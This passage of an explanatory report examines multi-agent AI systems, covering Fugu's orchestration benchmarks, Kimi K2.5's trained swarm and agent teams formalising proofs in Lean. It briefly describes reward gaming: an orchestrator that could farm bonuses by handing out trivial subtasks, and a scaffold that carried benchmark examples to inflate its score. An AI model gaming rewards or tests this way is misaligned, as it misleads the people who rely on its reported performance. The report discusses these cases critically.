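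The results were further apart in a project on classical Japanese letters, whose characters are scattered over the page. Each system wrote and improved a program to work out their reading order. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match with an expert's reading, Fugu-Ultra's program scored 0.776 over 25 pages, against 0.642 for the best single model and 0.473 for the ordinary Fugu. This is Fugu-Ultra's most impressive win in a test where all systems used the same search procedure, though the test did not hold the number of tokens equal.

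### Two stronger models outside the pool

Sakana AI also compared Fugu with Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos Preview, neither of which was in the pool. Mythos Preview had never been on general sale. Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026, but US export controls removed it and Mythos from the market worldwide three days later, according to Noqta (2026). Sakana AI could not have used either model as a worker when Fugu went on sale later that month.

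The comparison therefore tests whether models that a company can still buy can replace a stronger one that it can't. *Fugu Blends Models Task by Task* reports that both versions of Fugu beat both Anthropic models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench, and that Fugu-Ultra also beat them on CharXiv. Fable 5 was ahead on SWE-Bench Pro and SciCode. Build Fast with AI puts Fable 5's SWE-Bench Pro score at 80.3, 6.6 points higher than Fugu-Ultra's, and that gap is larger than Fugu-Ultra's lead over Opus 4.8. Combining the available models closed part of the gap to Fable 5 in software engineering and all of it on some shorter tests.

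The Decoder's *Sakana AI's Fugu orchestrates multiple LLMs to match Anthropic's Fable and Mythos* (2026) suggests that Fugu would probably score higher if its pool included the two Anthropic models. That is likely, but the gain over Fable 5 alone might be small. As in the earlier selection example, weaker models help only on tasks that the strongest one fails, and only if the orchestrator assigns those tasks to them.

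### How long a lead lasts

Fugu's first lead on SWE-Bench Pro lasted two months at most. The April beta of Fugu-Ultra scored 54.2, slightly above Opus 4.6 at 53.4. Anthropic published its report on Opus 4.8 on May 28, and by June Sakana AI listed that model, used on its own, at 69.2, 15 points above the beta. Both Opus scores came from Anthropic, so a change in which company ran the tests can't explain the rise.

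Fugu-Ultra then regained the lead over its workers by using the new models, and its score rose from 54.2 to 73.7. Changing the orchestrator but keeping the old workers would probably have produced a smaller gain, so the improvement came mainly from other companies' better models.

The beta's lead on GPQA Diamond lasted longer. Its score of 95.1 was still higher than any of the three workers' scores in June. But Gemini 3.1 was the best worker on this benchmark in both April and June, so the beta had not yet been compared with a new top worker. There was also little room to score higher, because a score of 95 leaves only about ten questions unsolved.

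Sakana AI updates the pool and retrains its orchestrators as new models appear. It expects to need about two weeks for each new frontier model, partly because Fugu can't learn when to choose a model until that model's success on the training questions has been measured. A buyer who always wants the highest score may do better with the new model alone during those two weeks. After that, the combined system can catch up if the new model's owner lets Sakana AI use it.

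One of the earlier predictions about Sutton's argument was that if having many agents is a disadvantage in itself, a mixed pool's lead over its best member should shrink with each generation of models. Fugu-Ultra's lead grew between April and June on all three benchmarks with both sets of scores. But it grew by only half a point on GPQA Diamond, and the other two increases are hard to trust because the sources of the workers' scores changed. Sakana AI had also improved its method in the meantime. Testing the prediction would require several generations of models, evaluated the same way each time.

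### Later versions and outside tests

Sakana AI released Fugu-Ultra v1.1 in July. Its announcement, *Announcing Fugu-Ultra v1.1 and Claude Code interface for Fugu*, reports gains of up to 7.9 points over the June version, with especially strong results on two programming tests, Terminal-Bench 2.1 and ProgramBench. Version 1.1 uses newer workers, still not including Fable 5, and it beat Fable 5 on complex programming and reasoning tasks. Fable 5 had led on some of these tests in June.

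Two more systems followed on September 11. Sakana AI's *Introducing Fugu Max and Fugu Ultra v2* (2026) reports that Fugu-Ultra v2 scored best or tied for best on five of eight benchmarks. On Chartography, which tests chart interpretation, it scored 48.3, compared with 29.5 for Fable 5 and 27.3 for Opus 5. On DeepSWE, a software engineering benchmark, it scored 74.3, higher than models that cost three to five times as much per token.

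The margin on Chartography is strikingly large. Fugu-Ultra's improvement since June is harder to judge, because none of the five benchmarks it led was in the June table and one of them is Sakana AI's own collection of programming tasks.

The makeup of the pool is also less clear than it was in June. Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra were not in it. The announcement describes the pool as open and specialized models, but it also mentions "the frontier models it orchestrates", and Sakana AI doesn't tell customers which models handled a request. The September scores are therefore good evidence that a combined system can compete with models outside its pool, but weaker evidence of how much it improves on its best member, since outsiders don't know which model that is.

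Sakana AI designed Fugu Max for low cost. It draws on the company's largest pool of models, which includes NVIDIA's open Nemotron models. Sakana AI compared it with models in a similar price range on ten benchmarks. It had the best score on six, and on seven it extended the Pareto frontier, the set of systems that no rival beats on both price and score. These results support the idea that cheap specialists can compete on cost at a given quality. But the comparison uses price per token, and the cost of a job also depends on how many tokens each system uses to finish it.

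In late 2026, Sakana AI still offered Fugu-Ultra v2 and the first version of Fugu Max on its product page, although Anthropic and OpenAI had released newer models. It also offered Fugu Cyber, a version for security work, which solved 86.9% of the tasks in the CyberGym benchmark. Sakana AI describes this score as comparable to those of GPT-5.5-Cyber and Mythos Preview, two leading models for such work.

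Outside users were less impressed than the benchmarks would suggest, at least at first. In the tests that The Decoder collected in June, AI researcher Ethan Mollick found Fugu-Ultra extremely slow. His usual programming tests took 30 minutes, and the results were acceptable but worse than Fable 5's. Another user had it build a 3D game, which was notably worse than GPT-5.5's and needed seven or eight rounds of repairs before it ran. But several developers praised Fugu-Ultra's code reviews, rating them about as good as those of Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5.

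One user asked Fugu-Ultra and Opus 4.8 to build a copy of the game *Crossy Road*. Fugu-Ultra took 22 minutes and cost $7.32, while Opus took 79 minutes and cost $37.85, but the user preferred Opus's version. These user tests are single attempts, mostly at visual programming, where several users thought Fugu was weak. They are still useful because they cover qualities that benchmarks of finished, checkable tasks leave out, such as whether a game looks good.

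Speed was still a problem in September. OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to many companies' models, reported a typical speed of seven tokens per second for Fugu Ultra v2. A 1,000-token answer takes more than two minutes at that rate. About 87% of requests succeeded over the three days OpenRouter measured. A system that depends on several models in sequence has more places where it can wait or fail, although OpenRouter's figures don't identify the cause.

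### Does mixing different models help?

Fugu-Ultra combines three possible advantages: different models, a trained orchestrator and more computation. Other studies come closer to isolating the first.

Zhang, Cui, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Overvaluing Multi-Agent Debate*, tested five debate methods on nine benchmarks. When the debaters were copies of one model, the methods often did no better than a single agent using step-by-step reasoning or self-consistency, even though they used more computation. Letting the debaters draw on different models consistently improved the results.

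That finding is evidence for mixed pools, but it doesn't show that the models need to debate. In the mixed teams that Ferreira and colleagues tested, a simple vote did slightly better than debate.

*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (Li, Lin, Xia and colleagues, 2025) found that mixing different models can work less well than combining several answers from the single best model, a method it calls Self-MoA. Compared with mixture-of-agents using different models, Self-MoA scored 6.6 percentage points higher on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an automated judge compares answers to everyday requests, and 3.8% higher on average across several tests that included general knowledge, mathematics and reasoning about code.

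This is because adding different models usually means adding worse ones. The more varied answers help, but their average quality is lower, and in these experiments quality mattered more. Mixing gave a slight advantage only in some cases where the models were about equally good overall but had different strengths.

The two studies are compatible because they use different baselines. Zhang and colleagues compared debates among different models with debates among copies of one model, while Li and colleagues compared a mixture of models with repeated attempts by the best available model. The second comparison is closer to the choice a customer faces, and the Fugu report doesn't include it.

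Fugu's workers meet the condition under which mixing helped on some benchmarks but not others. On CharXiv, GPQA Diamond and LiveCodeBench Pro, the three named workers score within about six points of each other, and their order changes across benchmarks. On SWE-Bench Pro they are 15 points apart, so based on Li and colleagues' result, adding the weaker two should hurt performance. Fugu-Ultra still beat Opus on that benchmark, possibly because a trained orchestrator can use a weaker model for a narrow purpose, such as checking a diagnosis, without giving its answer equal weight.

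NVIDIA's *ToolOrchestra* (Su, Diao, Lu and colleagues, 2025) also supports trained orchestration. It trained an 8-billion-parameter model to call on tools and other models, including GPT-5, and rewarded it for correct results, low cost and following the user's tool preferences. The model scored 37.1% on Humanity's Last Exam, compared with 35.1% for GPT-5, and was 2.5 times as efficient. On two other benchmarks, it beat GPT-5 at about 30% of the cost.

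Those savings are more significant than the two-point lead. The orchestrator could send easy steps to cheap models and use GPT-5 only for hard ones, whereas a customer who uses only GPT-5 pays its price for every step. But the system still needed a frontier model for the hard steps, and it was trained to use its tools, while GPT-5 was used without further training. The result is stronger evidence that learned orchestration can cut costs than that specialists can replace frontier models.

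Simpler products let people combine models without a trained orchestrator. OpenRouter's Fusion sends a question to several models and has another combine their answers. In 2026, Nous Research, which makes the open-source Hermes Agent, introduced mixture-of-agents presets, which are ready-made combinations of models. Sakana AI criticizes designs in which the same model always writes the final answer, because they rarely do better than that model on subjects outside its expertise. Fugu-Ultra can instead have Gemini combine the answers to a trivia question and GPT-5.5 combine the answers to a math question.

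Sakana AI could test how much this flexibility depends on having different companies' models by retraining Fugu-Ultra with a pool of only Opus 4.8 copies and running SWE-Bench Pro again with the same scaffold and token limit. If the score stayed near 73.7, mixing companies' models would be adding little to it, and Anthropic could build much the same system using only its own models.

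## Teams of agents trained to work together inside one laboratory

By June 2025, Anthropic had built a team of agents from its own models for the Research feature of its Claude assistant. According to Willison's notes, a lead agent running Claude Opus 4 assigned tasks to agents running the smaller Claude Sonnet 4. On Anthropic's internal test of research questions, this team scored 90.2% higher than a single Opus 4 agent.

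That gain is relative. If the maximum score is 100, the single agent scored at most 53, which left a team a lot of room to improve on it.

### How much of the gain came from extra tokens

The comparison did not give both systems the same token budget. Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* estimates that agents typically use about 4 times as many tokens as a chat, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. By those estimates, the team of agents used roughly 3.75 times as many tokens as a single agent would.

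According to daniel-guooo's *Multi-Agent Systems Are Really About Designing Parallel Work*, Anthropic analyzed the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a public test that asks for facts that are hard to find on the web. Token use alone explained 80% of the variation, and adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised that to 95%. The team's 90.2% gain came from a different test, so the 80% is not the share of that gain that came from tokens, although people sometimes read it that way. The analysis suggests that tokens mattered a great deal, but it doesn't show what Opus 4 would have scored alone with 3.75 times as many. The model also mattered. The Decoder reports that upgrading from Sonnet 3.7 to Sonnet 4 helped more than doubling the older model's token budget.

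Epoch AI instead interprets splitting the work as a way to use more computation productively, because language models could not yet make good use of that many tokens in a single context. If so, a fair test would compare the team with a single agent that has the same number of tokens and some way of clearing its context when it fills up. Anthropic didn't report that comparison, but Moonshot, the developer of Kimi, later published one that comes fairly close.

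Anthropic coordinated the Research team's agents through long, carefully written prompts that defined roles, such as a search subagent and a citations subagent, and set how many agents to start for each kind of task. Anthropic also warned that such teams were poorly suited to jobs where the agents need the same context or depend heavily on each other, which it said included most coding.

### A forecast that hand-written roles would disappear

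In August 2025, Epoch AI predicted that prompts like these would not last. It compared them to "let's think step by step", a phrase people used to add to their questions until training made it unnecessary. Laboratories were increasing their computing budgets and would probably spend some of the increase on training instances of a model to work together. A trained model could also set the number of helpers for an unfamiliar job, which no prompt can specify in advance. Epoch AI said it would not be surprised by major announcements of such models within a year or two.

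The forecast depends on how many jobs can be divided. Epoch AI called that an open problem, but believed most economically relevant tasks can be split into parts that share little context.

In February 2026, *Kimi K2.5* (Kimi Team, 2026) described the first clear case, a model that Moonshot had trained to create and direct its own helpers. The company calls this arrangement Agent Swarm.

### How Moonshot trained an orchestrator

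When Kimi K2.5 acts as an orchestrator, it has one tool for creating a sub-agent, given a name and a description of its role, and another for sending the sub-agent a task. Many sub-agents can work at the same time, each in its own context, and each returns a single message when it finishes. In one demonstration, a user supplied 32 video files containing 24 hours of recorded play from the game *Black Myth: Wukong* and asked for a web page with a timeline. The orchestrator created 32 sub-agents, one for each file, and later another nine to cut out clips.

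Moonshot trained only the orchestrator by reinforcement learning. The sub-agents ran on fixed, saved versions of a model, and training treated their messages as information for the orchestrator to use, like search results, and not as behavior to improve. Moonshot started with small models as sub-agents, which made training cheaper, and later moved to larger ones.

Freezing the sub-agents makes it easier to tell which decisions deserve credit. Suppose the bank's orchestrator uses three sub-agents, and the merger report gets the combined company's debt wrong because one of them misread a filing. If all three were learning from the quality of the report, training would discourage the other two's good work along with the mistake. A correct report could likewise reward a sub-agent whose mistake happened not to matter. When only the orchestrator learns, training only has to assign credit to its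 decisions, such as whether to split the job and what to ask for. The orchestrator also doesn't have to adapt to sub-agents that change while it learns to use them.

The Kimi team chose not to train the whole system end to end, even though Moonshot owned every part of it. The drawback is that the sub-agents never learn what output this orchestrator requires, such as which footnotes to keep in a summary.

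The orchestrator's reward has three terms:

reward = λ₁ × (credit for creating sub-agents) + λ₂ × (share of subtasks finished) + (quality of the final result)

The first term prevents what the team calls serial collapse, in which the orchestrator learns to do everything itself. An untrained orchestrator probably delegates badly, so it earns more reward at first by working alone, and it may never practice delegating enough to improve. But rewarding the use of sub-agents encourages the opposite problem, spurious parallelism, in which the orchestrator creates many sub-agents without dividing the work sensibly. The second term discourages this by rewarding subtasks that sub-agents complete.

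Suppose λ₁ and λ₂ are both 0.2 and each term ranges from 0 to 1. An orchestrator that works alone and succeeds earns a reward of 1.0. An orchestrator that divides the job among four sub-agents, all of which finish, earns 1.4 if the result is correct. One that creates 20 sub-agents, of which only five finish, earns 0.25 if the result is wrong. An orchestrator could still collect both bonuses by handing out trivial subtasks, so Moonshot gradually reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero, and by the end of training only the final result counted.

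Moonshot also limited how long a job could take, and it measured this by the longest branch. At each stage, it counted the orchestrator's own steps plus those of the slowest sub-agent, and then added up the stages to get the number of critical steps:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest sub-agent)

Suppose the orchestrator takes one step to start three sub-agents, which need 20, 30 and 50 steps, and one more step to write the answer. The job takes 102 steps in total but only 52 critical steps. If the orchestrator divides the same work into 33, 33 and 34 steps, the total stays at 102 but the critical steps fall to 36. Counting critical steps therefore rewards a good division of labor. Extra sub-agents add no critical steps as long as none of them is the slowest, so the count measures how long a customer waits, not how much computation the customer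 pays for.

The training tasks favored teams too. Moonshot designed them so that an agent working one step at a time would struggle to finish within its step limits, for example by requiring searches of many independent sources or the analysis of long documents. Moonshot did not prompt the model to work in parallel, but it increasingly did so as training progressed, and its accuracy also rose. One of the earlier tests of Sutton's argument was whether a trained orchestrator would keep delegating to other agents after much more training. Kimi's did, but on tasks that Moonshot had chosen because delegation would help, so it is still unknown whether the same would happen on ordinary work.

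### Kimi's gains against a fairer baseline

| Benchmark | Single agent | Single agent that clears its context | Swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 60.6 | 74.9 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch | 72.7 | – | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own swarm benchmark | 41.6 | – | 58.3 |

In WideSearch, a system must compile long lists of facts from many sources. Its score combines the share of correct items the system finds with the share of its returned items that are correct. Moonshot designed its own benchmark to include very large tasks, such as reading more than 100 documents or writing over 100,000 words.

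*Kimi K2.5* reports that its agent swarm scored 78.4 on BrowseComp, 17.8 points more than a single agent's 60.6. In the single-agent run, any task that exceeded the model's context of 256,000 tokens counted as a failure. Another single agent, which discarded its whole history whenever it got too long and then carried on, scored 74.9. That is four-fifths of the swarm's gain, without any sub-agents. The swarm's remaining lead of 3.5 points comes from a single run of the benchmark.

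Even those 3.5 points may reflect extra computation. On BrowseComp, the orchestrator could take up to 15 steps and each sub-agent up to 100, so a swarm with 20 sub-agents could take about 2,000 in total. The team reports that the swarm needed far fewer critical steps than the agent that cleared its context, but that figure counts only the longest branches. By the rule in *PACE*, the result is not yet evidence that coordination helps. The WideSearch comparison has the same weakness, and its single agent could not clear its context, so some of the 6.3-point gain may not come from coordination.

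These results fit Anchan and Sen's argument that much of a team's benefit comes from giving agents short, clean contexts. The Kimi team describes the swarm as a form of context management. It considers a swarm better than deleting history because each sub-agent keeps the details of its own subtask while the orchestrator keeps the overall plan.

The gain in speed is more convincing. On WideSearch, the swarm reached a score of 30% 3 times as fast as the single agent, and a score of 70% 4.5 times as fast. If both did the same total work, Amdahl's law implies that at least 78% of that work ran in parallel at the higher score. The self-organizing coding teams that Mieczkowski and colleagues tested were typically slower than one agent. Training probably explains part of the difference, but so does the task, because agents that search the web don't overwrite each other's files.

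### Large teams that write software and proofs

Some laboratories have also run much larger projects with teams of agents. *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic, describes having 16 agents write a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a processor can run. The agents produced 100,000 lines of code over nearly 2,000 sessions, for $20,000. Their compiler could build the Linux operating system's kernel for three kinds of processor. In 2025, Anthropic had called most coding a poor fit for teams of agents, so this was progress. However, a compiler is a favorable case because the agents can test it on existing programs.

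In September 2026, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Andrew Wiles proved it in 1995 in a 129-page paper. For a computer to check the proof, someone has to rewrite every step in a language such as Lean, including steps a mathematician would skip. Dozens of Claude agents did this in 11 days. They wrote 13 million lines of Lean with 29,500 intermediate theorems, and used about 6 billion output tokens.

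The agents' first attempts failed. They made some progress but soon lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. Anthropic attributes the later success to a switch to Prove2Me, a platform built by people for coordinating such work. DAPLab (2026), the Columbia University laboratory that developed Prove2Me, describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. An agent could split a difficult statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to prove. The platform also kept a plain-language description of each theorem so that agents could find and reuse each other's results. Tianyi Peng, who had helped design Prove2Me, occasionally told the agents what to work on first.

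This complicates Epoch AI's forecast, because a year after it appeared, one of the strongest laboratories still needed hand-built coordination for its most ambitious team project. But the coordination people built was mostly a shared record of the work rather than a fixed set of roles. ZenML's *Multi-Agent AI System for Advanced Mathematical Research and Proof Generation* (2026) summarizes another Anthropic project, in which Claude directed 60 sub-agents that tried to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The sub-agents sorted themselves into idea generators, validators and paper writers. They did not prove the hypothesis, but they produced a new partial result.

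By November, Anthropic needed less hand-built coordination for the Fermat proof as well. *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) describes a team of 1,000 agents that reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours without Prove2Me or a researcher's direction. One agent led 999 helpers. They claimed tasks and shared notes in an ordinary database, and submitted their proofs to a common store of files. The team used a third as many output tokens as the September team, and its proof was a seventh as long.

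However, the second team had a head start. Anthropic gave it 60 statements to prove, including 59 milestones on the way to the theorem, along with the necessary definitions and 47 lemmas that the September team had already proved. Much of the hardest planning, working out how to divide the problem, was therefore done before the agents began. The second team was also much larger and used a newer model, so we can't tell from the shorter time how much any one change contributed.

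Axiom Math, a company that builds AI for mathematics, took on an even longer proof, which shows that mathematicians have a complete list of the finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of finite symmetry. The proof runs to about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles. *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) reports that Axiom's staff directed dozens of agents for 24 days to produce a Lean version of about 43.1 million lines. The project exposed 34 noteworthy problems in the published arguments and had to resolve them.

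People had a larger role in this project than in Anthropic's. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 human contributors and shows the initial blueprint they gave the agents. The result is strong evidence of what people and a team of agents can do together, but weaker evidence that agents can organize such a project themselves.

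### What a single agent might have done

Neither the September proof of Fermat's Last Theorem nor Axiom's project had a single-agent control, which would have been difficult to run. At 100 tokens per second, one agent would need almost two years to write 6 billion tokens, and nearly eight months to write the November team's total of about 2 billion. Only a team could finish work on this scale in days, whether or not it improves the quality.

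Without that comparison, it is unclear whether the teams used their computation well. A single agent that worked for two years, regularly replacing its context with notes, might have finished with fewer tokens, because it would not have duplicated other agents' work or waited for them to agree on definitions. It might also have lost its way, as the first Claude teams did. The results don't show which is more likely, or how many agents would have been enough. A team of ten might have reached the same proof with fewer tokens but taken longer.

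Formal proof is also unusually well suited to teams. Lean checks every submission, so an agent can use another agent's theorem without reading the proof or trusting whoever wrote it. In the models described earlier, agents lose information at each handoff and coordinators misread reports. A checked theorem largely avoids both problems because its statement contains everything another agent needs to use it. The bank has no comparable way to check a sub-agent's claim that regulators are unlikely to oppose a merger, so success in Lean doesn't mean that a team of similar size could do the bank's research.

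### Many agents, one developer

The systems in this section use many agents but differ in how those agents came to work together:

| Team | Worker models | How the work was divided |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Research, 2025 | One company's | Prompts set the roles and the number of agents |
| Kimi K2.5 swarm | One company's | A trained orchestrator decided |
| Fermat proof, September 2026 | One company's | Agents split statements on a platform built by people |
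| Fermat proof, November 2026 | One company's | People supplied milestones, and a lead agent assigned work |
| Fugu-Ultra | Several companies' | A trained orchestrator decided |

Kimi's swarm and the Fermat teams are evidence that a single context will not always be enough. But they provide little support for the distributed path, because one company supplied all the models in each team. The "specialists" in Kimi's swarm differ mainly in the instructions the orchestrator writes for them. If dividing work among contexts is valuable, a frontier laboratory can do it with copies of its own model. Independent specialists would then have to compete with the laboratory's best team as well as its best single agent.

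Moonshot's method suggests that owning the sub-agents is only a limited advantage. They stayed frozen, so training did not require access to their weights, and Sakana AI trained Fugu-Ultra in a broadly similar way to direct other companies' models. Ownership still helps with cost, because Moonshot's training system could run up to 100,000 agent tasks at once, and a company using rivals' models for all that work would pay their prices even for failed attempts. Moonshot could also retrain the sub-agents along with the orchestrator, if it learns how to do that reliably.

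An open market would also need agents to cooperate without a common boss. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) reports that agents work together efficiently when they can treat each other as tools, with clear requests and responses. They have trouble when they must deal with each other as long-lived peers with their own goals and no clear hierarchy. Kimi's training teaches the first kind of cooperation. Independent suppliers could sell their agents' services as tools, but they would also have to negotiate, settle disputes and decide whom to trust.

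In an early example of cooperation across separate accounts, Anthropic researchers used three personal Claude subscriptions to formalize Vinogradov's theorem, which states that every sufficiently large odd number is the sum of three primes. The agents collaborated entirely through Prove2Me and finished in three days. All of them were Claude, but agents from rival companies could in principle contribute to such a project on the same terms, because Lean checks each proof regardless of who submits it.

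## How much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold

A company that can't train a frontier model can still build a specialized agent by putting someone else's model in a better scaffold, also called a harness. How much it can gain depends on how much of an agent's score comes from the scaffold rather than the model. When researchers compare general-purpose scaffolds, the choice of scaffold usually affects the score much less than the choice of model. Scaffolds fitted to one kind of task can raise scores much more, especially for weak models.

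### Separating the model from the scaffold

The basic experiment runs every model in every scaffold on the same tasks. Researchers can then hold the model fixed and see how far scores move when the scaffold changes, or hold the scaffold fixed and change the model. In this invented example, the elaborate scaffold helps only the weaker model:

| | Simple scaffold | Elaborate scaffold | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
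| Weaker model | 40% | 60% | 50% |
| Stronger model | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| Average | 55% | 65% | 60% |

Researchers often summarize such a table by dividing up its variance, a measure of how widely the scores spread around the overall average. They treat each score as a sum:

score = overall average + model effect + scaffold effect + interaction

Here the model effects are +10 and −10 points, and the scaffold effects are +5 and −5. With those effects alone, the weaker model would score 45% in the simple scaffold (60 − 10 − 5). It actually scores 40%, so the interaction for that pair is −5. For each of the other three pairs, the interaction is either +5 or −5. Squaring each effect and summing over the four pairs gives 400 for the model, 100 for the scaffold and 100 for the interaction. The model accounts for 67% of the variance, and the scaffold and the interaction for 17% each.

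These shares are a poor guide to what a particular buyer would gain. The elaborate scaffold adds 20 points to the weaker model's score and nothing to the stronger model's. The shares also depend on which models the researchers include. If the weaker model scored 10% without the elaborate scaffold and 30% with it, the scaffold would still add 20 points, but its share would fall to 4% and the model's would rise to 93%.

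In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) ran this experiment with five open models, five scaffolds and 107 medical tasks, repeating each combination three times. Averaged over four kinds of task, the model accounted for 58% of the variance in scores, the scaffold for 12%, the interaction between them for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%. On questions about long patient histories, the scaffold and the interaction together accounted for 40%. Changing the model moved scores more than changing the scaffold on all four kinds of task. But when they included only three of the five models, changing the scaffold moved scores more on the patient-history questions.

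### General scaffolds on unfamiliar tasks

*The Scaffolding Myth* (2026), a blog post about IBM's Exgentic study, reports that the choice of model explained 28.2% of the variance in performance and the agent architecture only 0.6%. The five scaffolds were OpenAI Solo, Claude Code, Smolagent and two versions of ReAct, a simple loop in which the model acts, receives the result and acts again. Their performance did not differ significantly once the analysis accounted for the model. According to *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026), the researchers tested each scaffold with each of five models on six benchmarks and did not customize any scaffold for a particular benchmark.

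The two figures add up to less than 29%, so most of the variance came from other sources, which could include differences between tasks, interactions and chance. The 0.6% measures how much the choice among five general scaffolds matters on unfamiliar work. It doesn't measure what a scaffold adds to a bare model, because every agent had one. Nor does it cover a scaffold that the bank had refined over hundreds of merger reports.

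The agents also had no memory of earlier tasks. *The Scaffolding Myth* argues that memory is where a scaffold is most useful, and reports scores 12 points higher when an agent retrieved good notes from past work than when it retrieved poor ones. That comparison covers only ten tasks, and the notes may have been better for the easier tasks.

### Commercial coding scaffolds

Many programmers believe that coding products made agents much more capable. *You're gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* argues that much of the improvement during one period came from Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex rather than from better models. It criticizes METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, for not testing models in those products.

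METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares the time horizons of the same models in different scaffolds. An agent's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled person, that the agent completes half the time. METR resampled the results many times to see how much the differences depended on chance. Opus 4.5 did better in Claude Code than in ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and GPT-5 did better in Codex than in METR's own Triframe scaffold in 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant.

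The Opus comparison is also relevant to teams of agents, because Claude Code can start subagents and ReAct can't. This ability brought no detectable benefit here. However, METR's tasks run without a user, while people usually check in on Claude Code and Codex as they work. GPT-5 in Codex sometimes ended a task by offering to do more, even though there was no user to reply.

Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, ran the same model in the same scaffold twice and counted how many results changed, a control that most comparisons lack. Their scaffolds were Claude Code, OpenCode and the much simpler mini-SWE-agent. On the 45 hardest tasks in SWE-bench Verified, switching scaffolds changed the outcome of 13% of tasks at the median, the same as rerunning the same model and scaffold. Switching models changed 26%. Opus 5.5, the strongest of the seven models they ran in all three scaffolds,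 solved 36 or 37 tasks in Claude Code, 37 in mini-SWE-agent and 38 in OpenCode.

With other models, the scaffold sometimes mattered. OpenCode trailed by 8 to 9 points with one Qwen model on a larger set of tasks, but led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points with a DeepSeek model on the hardest tasks. Small faults in a scaffold can look like differences in design. For example, OpenCode probably trailed with the Qwen model because, unlike Claude Code, it did not prompt the model to continue when a reply reached the length limit.

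Scaffolds differed more in cost than in score. Liu and Han found that, with one model, the most expensive scaffold cost three to four times as much as the cheapest but did not solve detectably more tasks. They report a similar pattern on 50 command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench Pro in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026). Three commercial-grade scaffolds differed by 0 to 8 points when they ran the same model, while the tokens they used per solved task differed by a factor of 40.

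### Scaffolds built for one kind of task

Scaffolds make more difference when their designers know the tasks in advance. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) covers 21,730 attempts by nine models on nine benchmarks. A scaffold designed for reproducing research papers beat a generalist scaffold in 9 of 12 comparisons, and one designed for repairing software beat it in 11 of 12. The generalist scaffold cost less in 20 of those 24 comparisons.

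On web navigation, Claude models did better with a scaffold called BrowserUse, while OpenAI's models did better with one called SeeAct. Kapoor and colleagues also point to a run that cost $1,577 and scored within two points of another that cost $171. They present this as an effect of the scaffold, but the two runs also used different models, so the difference in cost can't be attributed to the scaffold alone.

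The project also found that a scaffold can raise scores without making the agent better at the task. One scaffold for airline customer service contained examples from the benchmark itself, so the researchers discarded its results.

Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analyzed a larger set of results from the same leaderboard and estimated the reliability of each benchmark's rankings on a scale from 0 to 1. Rankings of model and scaffold pairs scored at least 0.935 on every benchmark, but rankings of the models alone, which should hold whatever the scaffold, scored between 0.148 and 0.841. On the web navigation benchmark with the lowest score, unlimited extra tasks would have raised reliability from 0.148 to only 0.153, because the uncertainty came from testing only two scaffolds.

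Hardy and colleagues also estimated an 84% probability that success on individual tasks varied more with the scaffold than with the model. A scaffold can therefore change which tasks an agent solves without changing its average score. That would fit a small overall share like Exgentic's 0.6%. The difference matters to a bank that cares more about filings than about the average task. All these estimates are rough, though, because each benchmark had two or three scaffolds.

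### Letting a program search for the scaffold

The largest gains come from systems that write and test scaffolds automatically. *Meta-Harness* (2026) describes a system in which a coding agent has access to a folder with the code of every scaffold tried so far, its scores, and complete records of what the model did. The agent reads what it finds useful and proposes a new scaffold, which the system tests before adding the results to the folder. The complete records matter because a small change in what a scaffold stores may cause a failure many steps later, and a short summary could leave that out.

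*Harness-Zero* (2026) tests this method on the USPTO benchmark. Without any change to the models' weights, the optimized scaffold raised DeepSeek-V4-Flash's score from 33% in mini-SWE-agent to 58%, and a smaller Qwen model's from 16% to 48%. The Qwen model in the optimized scaffold scored 15 points higher than DeepSeek-V4-Flash in mini-SWE-agent.

*Grow the Harness, Not the Context* (2026) goes further toward making the model interchangeable. Its system turns recurring steps, such as operating a web page, into ordinary code that later tasks can reuse. On WebArena-Verified, a web navigation benchmark, three models all scored about 45% with this scaffold. With plain tool calling, their scores ranged from 6.7% for a very small Qwen model to 30.0% for an open OpenAI model. The scaffold also cut the cost of running the agents by at least 74%, not counting the cost of building it.

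These results are consistent with the Exgentic study, which compared general scaffolds that nobody had adapted to its benchmarks, whereas the searches used feedback from the kind of task on which they were later tested. Search puts part of the skill into the program, so less depends on the model. This is among the most encouraging evidence for anyone who wants to compete using cheap specialists, provided the work repeats often enough to recover the cost of the search. Search also uses computation in place of a designer's insight, so the bitter lesson is a much weaker objection to it than to hand-written scaffolds.

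A higher score may still overstate how much an agent has improved. *Elicitation or Expansion?* (2026) points out that an optimized scaffold may help an agent solve new problems, or may only put answers it already had into the format the test requires. In one case, the agent scored higher overall with the optimized scaffold but was less able to solve the harder problems.

### Whether better models need less scaffolding

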